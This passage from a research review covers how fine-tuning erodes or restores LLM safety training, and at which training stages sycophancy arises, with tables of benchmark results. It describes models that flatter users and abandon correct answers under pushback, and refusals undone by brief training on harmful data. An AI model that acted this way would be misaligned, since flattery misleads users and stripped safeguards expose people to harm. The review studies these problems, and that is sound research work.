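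Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on smaller sets of unsafe answers or negative reviews. The models trained on more safe or positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training. This fits poorly with a simple reading of the law, under which a larger alignment dataset should be harder to undo. Ji and colleagues explain this by saying that the models with more initial fine-tuning had moved further from their pre-trained state. But training on unsafe answers would make any model less safe, so the fall alone doesn't prove that models tend to return to that state.

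Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran a better test of the pull back towards earlier behaviour. They gave base models supervised safety training, then fine-tuned some of them on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, and those models still became less safe. Models later fine-tuned on unsafe data quickly returned to their earlier behaviour, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to misbehave also recovered after a few updates on benign data.

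The variety of the safety data made a difference. The researchers compared four datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained on more varied data became safer and lost their safety more slowly. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull away from safe behaviour grows with

p × (q₁² + q₂² + …)

where p is the probability of a safe answer and each q is the share of safe answers that continue with a particular token. If every safe answer begins the same way, the sum is 1. If ten openings are equally common, it is 0.1, and the pull is a tenth as strong. This is a reason to doubt that LIMA's uniform style is a good model for safety data, even if it works well for helpfulness.

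Models that lost their safe behaviour still kept some trace of their safety training. Huang, Chen and Dong found that these models relearned safe behaviour faster if their original safety training had been longer. Misbehaviour came back in the same way after benign training had suppressed it, so a test of current behaviour can miss how easily a model would change.

The kind of later training also matters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the examples most likely to trigger the return are those far from what the aligned model would write. This matches the earlier evidence that training on a model's own responses causes less forgetting. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on mathematics and programming and tested them on 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal,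 truthfulness and flattery. Scores moved by an average of 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

The SFT shifts were improvements about as often as losses, so even here drift was not always harmful. A stronger KL penalty reduced both the improvements and the losses. Staying close to the starting model made sense here because these models were already aligned, but a base model that barely changes keeps its faults.

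Almost all this evidence comes from models that learned safety through SFT, and Huang, Chen and Dong leave DPO and RLHF to future work. RLHF doesn't seem to protect models fully, though. Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmful data soon undid the refusals of Llama 2's chat version, which had been trained with RLHF.

### Does preference training cause flattery?

Flattery, or sycophancy, is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The usual explanation is that people like agreement and RLHF trains models to give people what they like. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people and preference models often preferred well-written flattery. With a KL penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, even a slight preference for it could make flattery far more common.

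Yang and colleagues tested three open model families after each stage of training to find out when sycophancy appears. For the preference stage, SmolLM3 used a method related to DPO, and the other two used DPO itself. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses on three benchmarks. The pushback benchmark measures how often the model drops a correct answer when the user disputes it. The opinions benchmark measures how often it sides with the user's stated view, and 50 per cent is neutral. The advice benchmark measures how often it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

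| | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
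| Advice, Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased flattery in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the flattery was already present after SFT, which agrees with the finding in *Value Drifts* that SFT sets most of a model's stances. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came from the final reinforcement learning stage.

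These results don't rule out human preferences as a source of flattery, however. Models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so SFT may pass on flattery that began with human raters. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three families, preferred answers in the preference data activated an internal direction associated with flattery more strongly than rejected ones did. Other models wrote the preference pairs for Olmo 3, so its DPO stage can't show what models learn from human approval.

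In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about Olmo 3 7B, that sycophancy emerges at the DPO stage. Further training the SFT model with SFT on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six methods that train on contrasts between answers raised it at least as much as DPO. They argue that the model picks up sycophancy from the teacher model's answers, even when the data looks neutral.

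Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger. When a user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after the model had answered, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base did, and the increase began at the SFT stage. DPO then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

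The base models in Yang and colleagues' pushback test often gave in, but they faced up to four rounds of increasingly detailed arguments. This is weaker evidence of flattery than giving in to a bare objection, which offers no reason to change position.

Counting changed answers can also hide how much a user influences a model. Yao and colleagues measure the model's lead (the log-odds of its own answer against the suggested one) and the push (how much the suggestion reduces that lead). The model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A base model with a lead of 1 could change its answer after a push of 1.5, while a post-trained model with a lead of 6 would keep its answer after a push of 3, even though the user influenced it twice as much. Post-training made leads much larger, which can make a model look less sycophantic than it is. Their tests covered short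 exchanges and mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Comparing safety on one base model

None of these studies compares refusal and honesty after light SFT and after preference training on the same base model. The closest is the Llama 2 comparison by Chen, Perin and colleagues, in which the official chat version was safer and more truthful than the one fine-tuned on LIMA's examples. But Meta trained the chat version with far more supervised data as well as RLHF, so either could explain the gap.

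A proper comparison would start from a base model without safety training. Base models can no longer be assumed to lack it, and Huang, Chen and Dong left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety tests for that reason. The comparison would need one light SFT version trained with LIMA's 13 refusals, another trained with a few hundred varied refusals, and a version of each with preference training added. The tests would have to count needless refusals and flattery as well as harmful answers.

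Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether LIMA's weak refusals come from too few safety examples or from the lack of a preference stage. If there are too few examples, a developer could write more in a few days. If the model needs preference training, more example refusals won't be enough, and the developer will also need comparisons between the model's own good and bad answers.
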